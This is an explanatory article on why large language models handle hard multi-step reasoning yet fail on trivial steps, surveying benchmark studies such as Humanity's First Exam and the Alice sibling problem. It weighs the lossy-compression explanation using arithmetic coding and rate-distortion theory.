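# Why large language models handle hard multi-step problems and then fail on trivial steps, and whether lossy compression explains it

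## How a language model works through a problem, and what needs explaining

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text one small piece at a time. They can now carry out long chains of mathematical reasoning, but they still make elementary errors in work that is otherwise correct. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source models on 50 grade-school arithmetic word problems, which they had lengthened with extra clauses (a few more customers, each buying a few more DVDs). In one answer, the model wrote out the right sum, 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 6, but gave the total as 32 instead of 28. Counting one of the 4s twice would give 32, and repeating or omitting a term in the final sum was a common error in the test.

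Errors like this are interesting because language models can also solve research-level mathematics problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten unpublished research problems in the third round of First Proof, a test that working mathematicians set and mark. A solution could pass with minor errors if an author could easily correct them. Models also make small mistakes at this level. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model that same month, and that three were taken down within days because of a sign error.

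### Producing one token after another

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words but can also be digits, plus signs or full stops. Each token enters the model as a vector, which is a list of numbers. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the vectors then pass up through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them, and the top layer produces a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one.

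The numbers that determine these operations are the model's weights, or parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. To set the weights, developers feed the model stretches of text with the last token (a word or part of a word) missing. A separate program, the optimizer, compares the model's probabilities with the missing token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. If the model gave the missing token a probability p, the penalty is −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole training text. The formula is the same whether the missing token is the total of a sum or an adjective. A situation that seldom occurs in the text adds little to the average, however simple it may look to a person.

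Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. When someone uses the model, the software around it picks one token based on the probabilities. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens.

Because a model samples its output, its errors can be random or repeatable. Suppose that after the equals sign in the DVD sum, the model gives the correct total, 28, a probability of 96 per cent and 32 a probability of 3 per cent. It will write 32 in about three runs in a hundred, and a second attempt will probably be right, so the error is random. If the probabilities are reversed, the model will write 32 in nearly every run and asking again will probably not help, so the error is repeatable. A reader can't tell from a single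 transcript which kind of error it contains.

The software adds the drawn token to the end of the text and uses the lengthened text as the input for the next token. Every further token depends only on the fixed weights and the text so far, called the context. The model has no separate memory that could hold the correct total of 28. If the problem goes on to ask what the DVDs earned at a given price, the model continues from a text that gives the total as 32.

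The same mechanism explains why writing out steps helps. A chain of thought consists of the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It splits a problem too large for one pass through the layers into smaller ones, and the model can use the earlier results in solving each. Reasoning models are models that developers have trained, through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. The Indian Express describes such a model working through thousands of maths problems and learning which methods lead to the right answer. If the check covers only the final answer, a chain that reaches the right answer earns the same reward whether or not it contains a faulty step.

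A wrong step and a wrong answer need separate marks. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators marked the two separately for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a chain of reasoning could count as faulty even when its answer was correct. The instructions include a physics problem in which a body falls from height R. Step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and the later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 contains a different mistake, which produces the wrong final answer. Annotators still had to mark step 2, the earliest false statement. Finding the first error in a chain is therefore easier than finding the error that caused the wrong answer.

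An error in the written steps does not always carry through to the final answer, either. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mistakes in chains of thought and had models continue from them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given a chain with an arithmetic error, wrote that $7 less than $40 is $33 and went on to the correct answer. So earlier text influences what follows without fully determining it, and a model that can add may detect a wrong sum in its own context. In the DVD problem, the wrong total came at the end, so no later step could correct it.

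### Easy for people and easy for a model

A step is "trivial" here if nearly any adult would get it right without special knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test made up of such tasks, used a similar standard. Each question had to be simple to explain and solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and a failure on it had to look absurd beside the model's other abilities. Both standards are based on what people find easy, so a step can meet them and still be hard for a program that acquired its abilities in another way.

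Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small GPT-type model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote each puzzle as a string of tokens, with 16 for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop to mark the end. He trained the model only on a million solutions that a conventional algorithm had produced from random starting boards. The model failed on two of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played. Memory cannot account for this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

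Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. The model made several moves and lost by trying to shift a tile that could not move. It also lost when the board was already solved and the only correct output was the full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent, so in the terms above these errors are repeatable.

The cause is that easy boards rarely come up by chance. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would contain, on average, fewer than one. Every training solution ended with a one-move puzzle, since the last move always completes the grid. But that position appeared after dozens of earlier moves, and practically never as the 16 tokens at the start. A person would recognize the same board in both places, but the training text represents it with different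 strings.

Commercial models train on a large part of the written record rather than on one puzzle, so their failures may not all have this cause. But the demonstration does show that the order of difficulty for a model can be the reverse of the order for a person. Zhao and colleagues found a milder case when they trained small models from scratch to add four numbers. People start with the units digit because the carries come from there. The models learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the answer backwards, units first.

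Exams can mislead for the same reason. A person who passes a hard mathematics exam can add eight small numbers, so examiners don't check that separately. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that tests designed for humans make unstated assumptions, including that the candidate has not memorized large portions of the internet. An examiner can therefore infer less about a model's easier skills from a high score than about a student's from the same score.

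### Three kinds of failure

People use the same examples for three things that are worth keeping apart.

One kind of failure is the slip, a wrong elementary step in an otherwise sound chain of reasoning. The total of 32 is a slip, and the sign error in the OpenAI manuscripts was very likely one too, though signs can be hard to get right in a long calculation and human mathematicians make sign errors too. *EternalMath* (2026), a test built from recent research mathematics, classes failures in heavy calculation as "calculation drift" and reports that they become more frequent as the reasoning grows more complex. In that test, however, the most common sequence of errors began with a gap in the model's knowledge of a specialized theorem.

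Many failures on hard problems happen at the difficult steps rather than the trivial ones, and the difficulty is enough to explain them. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave research problems to four AI systems and had experts referee the proofs. The referees repeatedly found proofs that worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail but gave only a vague argument for the hardest step, or cited a paper that did not contain the result. One rejected proof relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample.

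A variant failure is a wrong answer to a simple question when the model can answer a closely related one. Mitchell cites a test by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190; subtracting them gives 185. All the models in the test did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. Variant failures are easy to confuse with random errors, since the model sometimes succeeds in both cases, but random errors come and go even when the wording stays the same, because the model draws different tokens on each run. Kelly and colleagues measured both by arranging their questions in families of four close variants and running them repeatedly.

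Most models also get some of the same simple questions wrong. The best-known recent example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. When the firm Opper put the question to 53 models in 2026, 42 said to walk, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. Opper ran each model only once, so the result shows that the mistake was widespread, but not that any one model would make it every time. IBM has argued that the episode also reflects ambiguity about what the person asking intends.

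The three failures differ, so a theory may explain one well and the others badly. The car-wash answer takes only a sentence or two, so the length of the reasoning can hardly be the cause. The DVD sum involves no trick or missing fact, yet a model that adds single digits correctly elsewhere got it wrong. In the kiwi problem, an irrelevant remark changed the answer.

Popular accounts usually group all these cases under the phrase "jagged intelligence", which Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined in 2024. "Some things work extremely well (by human standards) while some things fail catastrophically", he wrote in a social media post quoted by The Indian Express, adding that it is not always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with the human brain, whose different abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood. The related phrase "jagged frontier" comes from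 a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and others. Kelly and colleagues cite that paper for the idea that the boundary of what a model can do includes some very complex tasks but excludes some that look trivial. Both phrases describe the pattern without explaining its cause.

### Five explanations

Researchers and commentators have proposed five main causes, and a single error may have more than one. On the lossy-compression view, the weights cannot hold everything in the training text, so training keeps the broad patterns and drops detail, and the model fails where it needed the detail. A second view is that if every step carries even a small chance of error, a long enough chain of steps will probably contain one. A third is that models learn shortcuts, which give the right answer on most training text without carrying out the procedure the problem requires. A fourth is that failures come from the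 model's design, including the way tokens hide letters and digits, the way the model picks out relevant parts of its context, and the limited number of layers each token passes through. The fifth is that developers have trained models hardest where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and that many of the errors people mock come from weaker free models or badly made tests. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports remarks in which Karpathy put forward part of this last view.

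## How often strong models fail on simple tasks

To choose among these explanations, we need to know how often the failures happen and on which tasks. Four research groups have measured this with questions that most adults would find easy or, at worst, tedious. The newest and broadest of their tests is Humanity's First Exam (HFE), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on its 544 questions, which are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of a neon sign and name the colour of the third letter of each word. For another, it has to look at a picture of coffee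 mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

The models had no web search and could not run code. The best were nearly perfect on a single attempt but did noticeably worse when they had to be right every time.

### Right once and right every time

Because a model's answers vary between runs, testers use several scores. The commonest is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Two others cover a number of attempts, k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, credit the first to a 2021 paper by Chen and others and the second to a 2024 paper by Yao and others. If a model answers a given question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

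pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and four attempts, pass@4 is 0.9999 and pass^4 is 0.66. A benchmark's score is the average over all its questions.

Testers don't know p, so they run each question m times and count the correct answers, c. If they then pick k of the m runs at random, the chance that all k are correct is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k). HFE ran each question six times. If a model gets five of the six right, only five of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the wrong answer, so that one error cuts the question's pass^4 from 1 to one third.

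HFE's main score, family pass^4, is stricter still. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. A more lenient score, family pass@4, gives credit for what Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If that takes only one correct answer to any of the four questions, a model could score 100 per cent and still fail some questions on every attempt.

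The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on pass@1 and 100 per cent on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8 per cent on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8 per cent on single attempts and 92.4 per cent on family pass^4, a shortfall equivalent to about ten families. On family pass^4, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 per cent. If Astra's wrong answers had been spread at random across all the questions, its family pass^4 would have been about 70 per cent, since 0.978^16 is 0.70. Its actual score is much higher, so its errors cluster in a small number of families.

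### What the HFE scores measure

The same models would almost certainly score higher than this on a random sample of simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models get wrong. They drew up a list of basic skills from social media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes, then wrote new seed questions for each skill. They tried every seed four times on each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a seed only if at least one of those 20 attempts failed. A question that each model answered correctly 97 per cent of the time would have had a 46 per cent chance of being kept.

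The filter can also err in the other direction, by excluding questions that only newer models fail. Kelly and colleagues applied it in May and June 2026, before the top-scoring models came out, and it rejected any question that the five older models always answered correctly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reports significant progress on the test over the six months before its release. Some of that progress may reflect the questions' focus on older models' weaknesses.

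People don't get all of these questions right either. Faisal reports that four people tried each seed and at least three had to answer it correctly. They averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, which is lower than the pass@1 of the top five models. The comparison isn't exact, because the models also answered the variations, and we can't tell from single attempts how often a person would get 16 out of 16. Still, the best models seem to make fewer mistakes here than people. Their mistakes are surprising because of what else the models can do, and because people tend to expect a machine to be consistent.

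Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), these include misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). HFE has more questions with pictures (316) than without (228), but that explains only part of why most errors were visual, because on average a question with pictures drew at least about twice as many wrong answers as one without. Longer reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

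Only a fairly small part of HFE is relevant to slips in written reasoning. If the 73 per cent figure holds for the top five models, they got at most about 2 or 3 per cent of the text-only answers wrong, on questions that Kelly and colleagues chose because they are hard for models. Three of the 136 families test ordinary arithmetic, eight test whether a model can manipulate symbols strictly by rule, and 13 test whether it can obey an instruction that goes against its usual way of writing. Every question stands alone, so HFE does not measure how often a model makes such a mistake in the middle of a long proof.

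### Longer tasks that are no harder

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge et al., 2025), an earlier study from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, examined long tasks made of easy steps. The researchers wrote programs that generate simple problems of any length, so that they could increase the amount of work without making any single step harder. In the simplest task, a model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and counts how often each word on a short list occurs. A longer list or paragraph requires more counting of the same kind.

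Each model got 20 random problems at every setting. The counting scores are pass@5, so a model got credit for a problem if any of five attempts was right. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. The short paragraphs had a minimum length of 50 and the long ones 150.

| Words to count | Paragraph | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
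| 1 | short | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | long | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | short | 100 | 85 | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| 3 | long | 95 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| 6 | short | 100 | 75 | 95 | 80 | 50 |
| 6 | long | 95 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 0 |

These scores are generous because a model gets credit for a problem if any of its five attempts is correct. GPT-4o's 30 per cent in the last row means that it failed all five attempts on 14 of the 20 paragraphs. Counting a single letter in a paragraph was harder for most models than counting words. The reasoning model o1 solved every problem, but no other model in the counting test scored above 30 per cent.

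Even o1 scored below 40 per cent when it had three or more words to count and the paragraph length was at least 2,000. Many adults would lose count too, although checking whether each word is on the list is trivial. The study is therefore better evidence of how accuracy falls with length than of whether models are worse than people at long, dull tasks.

The other tasks followed the same plan. In one, the model reads a story about people who own, give away and swap apples, and works out how many someone ends up with. The researchers could lengthen the chain of deductions or add irrelevant remarks about other people's generosity. In another, the model picks the negation of a logical formula from four options. In a third, it plans a trip through a given number of cities on a budget. In most cases accuracy dropped as the problems got longer, in reasoning models as well as ordinary ones.

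Malek and colleagues found several kinds of failure in the models' answers. Sometimes a model followed the right method but got one step wrong, as o1 did on an apple problem. Sometimes it overlooked something in a long text, such as one occurrence of a word or an essential statement surrounded by irrelevant ones. On the logic tasks, models often skipped the computation and looked for a quick way to rule out options, which worked only when the formulas were small. Longer problems usually have both more steps and more text, so a drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which of these failures occurred.

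The same researchers also found that models did worse on easier versions of problems. They changed a few characters in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3, so the starting differences of 2, 2 and 4 can't reach 0. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

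The models did well on the originals and poorly on the unpuzzles, often repeating steps from the solution to the harder puzzle. To test whether the models could follow the easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to the third team when they meet a rival, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. So at least some of the failures came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle, and the models could often follow the logic without it.

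### The same family with different numbers

A famous puzzle is an unusual case because the original may appear many times in the training text. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a plainer problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer includes Alice herself, so if she has four brothers and one sister, each brother has two sisters. The researchers made four variations that changed only the numbers, none larger than seven, and ran each at least 30 times for every combination of model and prompt style.

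Accuracy differed greatly between the four variations. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. Each rate comes from 60 runs, so chance would seldom shift it by more than about 13 percentage points. The pattern held across three styles of prompt, including one that encouraged the model to think carefully and one that allowed only the final number. Averaging the four variations, or testing only one, would have hidden the difference.

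Nezhurina and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked a skill the problem requires. They kept the sentence about Alice's siblings and changed the question. In one control problem, the model had to give the number of brothers Alice's sister has, which is already in the text. In another, it had to add up Alice's siblings. In a third, it had to count the girls in the family, which takes the same addition as the original problem and gives the same answer. The models solved all of these, whatever the numbers, so they could parse the sentence, recognize Alice as a girl and add one to a small number. Unlike the controls, the original problem requires the model to see the family from the brother's side and include Alice among his sisters. All four variations of the original require this, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 solved one and failed another.

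Reasoning models did better on average, but the performance of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 still varied widely between versions of the problem. Non-reasoning models often gave confident, plausible explanations for their wrong answers, so readers had little warning of the errors.

A newer model that solves the Alice problem may not have acquired the missing ability. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on examples of the problem, its performance rose from near zero to strong on all the variations. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on versions published before and after its release, and took the difference as evidence that the older versions may have leaked into its training data. Repeating the test on current models would require new problems.

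### Finding a word in a list of four

*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on a very simple reasoning task, deciding whether a given item belongs to a set of four words or numbers, such as the suits in a pack of cards. The study used 22 of these sets and varied the order of the items, the punctuation and the phrasing. At least half of the question templates were short Python programs. Each model was given over 8.7 million prompts, for a total of more than 60 million.

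Accuracy ranged from 94.7 per cent for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, to 99.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. The test was large enough that the seven models still gave some 800,000 wrong answers in total. Larger models were not always more accurate, since the two Llama models with 70 billion weights did no better than the one with 8 billion. Every prompt told the model to answer with a single word, so the models could not go through the list in writing first, and the results don't show how they would have done if they had.

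Small changes to the questions affected the answers. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that the set Hearts, Clubs, Spades does not contain East, but got the question wrong when the researchers swapped Clubs and Spades. Hergert and colleagues also grouped questions that differed only in the order of the set, and found that a model's answers were inconsistent in a larger share of groups than its overall error rate would suggest. This is partly to be expected, because a group can have up to 24 orderings and counts as inconsistent if the model gets even one wrong. It is more telling that several models' accuracy changed depending on whether the question named the set or the item first, and that they did not all do better with the same order.

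The meaning of the items also affected accuracy, although it is irrelevant to the task. The researchers removed one item from a set, such as Spades from the four card suits, and tested whether the model would still say it was there. Qwen2.5-32B made this mistake in 0.134 per cent of cases, but wrongly accepted an item from an unrelated set in only 0.004 per cent. The two 70-billion-weight Llama models showed no such difference. Mistral-24B almost never accepted an absent item of either kind. In nearly all of its errors, it said that a listed item was missing.

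Phrasing affects performance on other tasks too. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions in six standard benchmarks without changing their meaning, then tested more than 20 models on them. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, a typical model answered between 20 and 24 per cent of the problems correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the figure was 37 per cent.

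To check that this was more than ordinary variation between runs, they gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording, by more than chance would explain. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 per cent of the time when it was different. Testing a model repeatedly on one wording therefore tends to overestimate how reliably it answers people who phrase the question differently.

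### What the tests have in common

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models behind the text-only results. The counting scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and the set-membership errors come from open models of about the same age. The widest swings on the Alice problem come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of models and their scores on abstract puzzles, dates GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 to November 2026. Of the four tests, only HFE includes these three models. HFE is good evidence that current models still sometimes fail on simple questions, but it can't confirm that they still miscount words or get the Alice problem wrong.

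In nearly all of the text tasks, the prompt contains the information the model needs, such as the paragraph to count, the numbers of brothers and sisters, or the four items in the set. The car-wash question is an exception, because the model has to supply the fact that a car must be present to be washed. So are a few of HFE's families, which test common sense about the physical world. A missing fact is therefore an unlikely cause of most of these failures.

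Models that fail these tasks often succeed on slightly different versions of them. GPT-4 solved the Alice problem with other numbers, Llama-3.3-70B got the card suits right in another order, and every model in the unpuzzle test did better with a new setting. But many models in the study by Nezhurina and colleagues scored close to zero on the Alice problem overall, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking failed all 20 of the longest counting problems in the table, with five attempts at each. These models may have lacked a working method for the task. In the other cases, the models had a method that worked on some inputs, and the question is why it failed on others that a person would consider equivalent.

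## The view that lossy compression of the training data causes the failures

One explanation is that the weights hold only an approximate copy of the training text, which is good enough for some inputs but not for others. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), an essay in The New Yorker, is the best-known version of this idea. It opens with an incident from 2013, when workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine stored only one of each group of similar-looking patches on the page and printed it in place of the others, and it had grouped the three labels together.

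This kind of compression is lossy, meaning that it saves space by permanently discarding some detail, as JPEG does with photographs. Lossless compression, such as the zip format, preserves every character. Chiang was interested in the copier because its errors didn't look like errors. The workers would have noticed a blurred number, but the incorrect 14.13 was sharp and legible. Chiang then imagined compressing all the text on the web to fit on a server with one per cent of the necessary space, by storing statistical regularities instead of words. The server could give the gist of a page but not quote it, and would fill any gaps with something plausible. On this account, ChatGPT's "hallucinations", its confident false statements of fact, are compression artifacts.

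### Prediction as compression

Language models have an exact connection with compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that any program that gives probabilities for the next token can also compress a text without losing any of it. The method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible first token, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the text's first token, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. Any number inside the final slice identifies the whole text, because a second copy of the model can recompute the slices and find which token's slice contains the number at each step.

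In their example, the text is "AIXI". The letter A has a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to the part between 0 and 0.45. The letter I then has a probability of 0.6, and the interval shrinks to the part between 0.09 and 0.36. Its width is now 0.27, which is 0.45 × 0.6. A short binary number is enough to pick out a wide slice, and each halving of the width costs about one more binary digit. The length of the code in bits is therefore close to

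−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. This is the same penalty, −log p, that training lowers, added up over the text and counted in bits. In the DVD sum, if the correct total of 28 has a probability of 96 per cent, encoding it takes 0.06 bits, while encoding 32 at 3 per cent takes about 5. The amount of compression depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. Training a model to predict text and training it to compress text are the same task.

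The compression can be very good. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, to compress the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their original size, against 32.3 per cent for the standard program gzip. Although its training data was mainly text, Chinchilla also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, which beat the image format PNG. But decoding the file requires the model, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the weights count as part of the compressed file, it is about 140 times as large as the original text.

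*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the full compressed file as two parts, the model and a code that records what actually came next wherever the model's predictions were uncertain. Together they reproduce the training text exactly, so the compression is lossless. An unusual surname or an exception to a rule takes many bits in the code if the model gave it a low probability. But nobody keeps the code after training, so a chatbot user has only the model. The weights alone are therefore a lossy copy of the training text.

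### Rate and distortion

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory to language models. The theory describes how accurate a lossy copy can be. The rate is the amount of information the copy keeps, in bits, and the distortion is the error caused by the information it loses. The function R(D) gives the lowest rate that can keep the distortion at or below D.

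Suppose a model has to store the answers to a very large number of yes/no questions. Yes and no are equally likely, and no answer gives any clue to another. Storing every answer takes one bit per fact. If the model may get a share D of the answers wrong, for any D up to one half, it needs

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

With half a bit per fact, H(D) must equal 0.5, so D is about 0.11. However well it is trained, the model will get at least 11 per cent of the answers wrong. The table compares this limit with the simpler plan of storing as many facts as possible exactly and guessing the rest.

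| Bits per fact | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate when storing some facts and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A code can make fewer errors than the simpler plan of storing one fact in three and guessing the other two, which has an error rate of 33 per cent. One such code splits the facts into groups of three and keeps one bit per group, which records whether most of the answers are yes or no. On recall, it gives the majority answer for all three. A quarter of the groups will have no errors and the rest will have one each, for an error rate of 25 per cent. Codes that use larger groups come closer to the lowest possible error rate, which is 17 per cent at a third of a bit per fact.

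When this code makes errors, it changes a value that differs from its neighbours to match them, so "yes, no, yes" comes back as "yes, yes, yes". The room labels on the photocopy changed in the same way.

Real knowledge is more regular than coin tosses, so it takes fewer bits to store. If nine answers in ten were yes, a lossless code would need only 0.47 bits per fact, and the model with half a bit per fact could store everything. If a rule determined all the answers, the model would need to store only the rule.

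### Why rare items go first

All the facts in that example counted equally. In real text, some come up far more often than others, and a compressor that is short of space has to decide where to spend its bits. Pan and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. Let pᵢ be the frequency of fact i, mᵢ the bits spent on it, Dᵢ(mᵢ) the loss that remains after spending them, and C the total capacity in bits. The best code then minimizes

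p₁D₁(m₁) + p₂D₂(m₂) + …, subject to m₁ + m₂ + … ≤ C.

They assume that the remaining loss on a fact shrinks exponentially as it gets more bits. If each bit halves that loss, and one fact comes up eight times as often as another, the first bit used for the common fact reduces the total loss eight times as much as the first bit used for the rare one. The common fact's second bit reduces it four times as much as the rare fact's first bit, its third twice as much, and its fourth by the same amount. When the total number of bits is fixed, facts that come up less often than a certain cutoff get none.

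To test this, the researchers trained small models on made-up biographies in which some people appeared much more often than others. A model with 7.2 million weights consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many times it went through the training data. Larger models had lower cutoffs. The researchers found a similar cutoff when they trained models on real web pages and quizzed them on obscure facts, using a measure of popularity in place of frequency.

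They also estimated how steeply frequency falls from common facts to rare ones on those web pages. By their formula, halving the loss caused by limited capacity would take four to seven times the capacity. So a larger model should retain rarer facts, but each further gain would take a larger increase in capacity than the last.

Every sentence uses grammar, so it is the most frequent pattern, and models learned it before facts in both the theory and the experiments. That may be why their errors are fluent. But the theory doesn't cover reasoning, and Pan and colleagues list "compositional reasoning" among the things they would like to add. Their results therefore show how models lose facts but don't explain how they lose the ability to carry out a step.

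### How much the weights can hold

Whether a model has to discard information depends on its capacity, which two groups have measured by training models on data with a known information content. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. They drew the birth date from 67,200 possibilities, so it carries about 16 bits. The employer, one of 263, carries about 8. The working city adds no information because the employer determines it. A whole biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name.

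The researchers trained models of many sizes on these biographies and calculated the smallest number of bits that could account for each model's accuracy. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight. This held for different architectures and when the researchers reduced each weight to 8 bits after training. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

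Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, for GPT-type models. They measured how much information a model retained about uniformly random data rather than how well it recalled facts about people, so the two figures need not agree. They then trained models on real text and separated what a model retained about its particular training set from what it had learned about text in general. As the training set grew, models memorized it until their capacity was full. Beyond that point they memorized less and began to generalize.

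These figures show that commercial-scale training is lossy. Conklin and colleagues mention a small open model, OLMo2 1B, which has about a billion weights and trained on 4 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store less than a thousandth of a bit per token. Chinchilla, a much larger model, still needed about two thirds of a bit to encode each character of Wikipedia, and most tokens are several characters long. Repetition in the training text narrows this gap but is very unlikely to close it. The figures don't show whether the lost information includes anything needed for an elementary step.

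### Compression inside the model

Conklin and colleagues argue that lossy compression is the best description of training as a whole. They looked at the vectors that a model computes as it reads. Call the text up to a given token X, the model's vector for that token Z, and the text that follows Y. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that the vector carries about the earlier text, and I(Y;Z) is the number it carries about the later text. An ideal vector would keep only as much about the past as helps to predict the future. The information bottleneck, a version of rate-distortion theory from 1999 onwards associated with Naftali Tishby, expresses this as minimizing

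I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth. When β is close to zero, the best plan is to discard everything; when it is very large, the best plan is to keep everything that bears on the future. As a score for how well a model compresses, the researchers used the ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z), which they call optimality. A score of 1 means that every bit kept about the past also carries a bit about the future.

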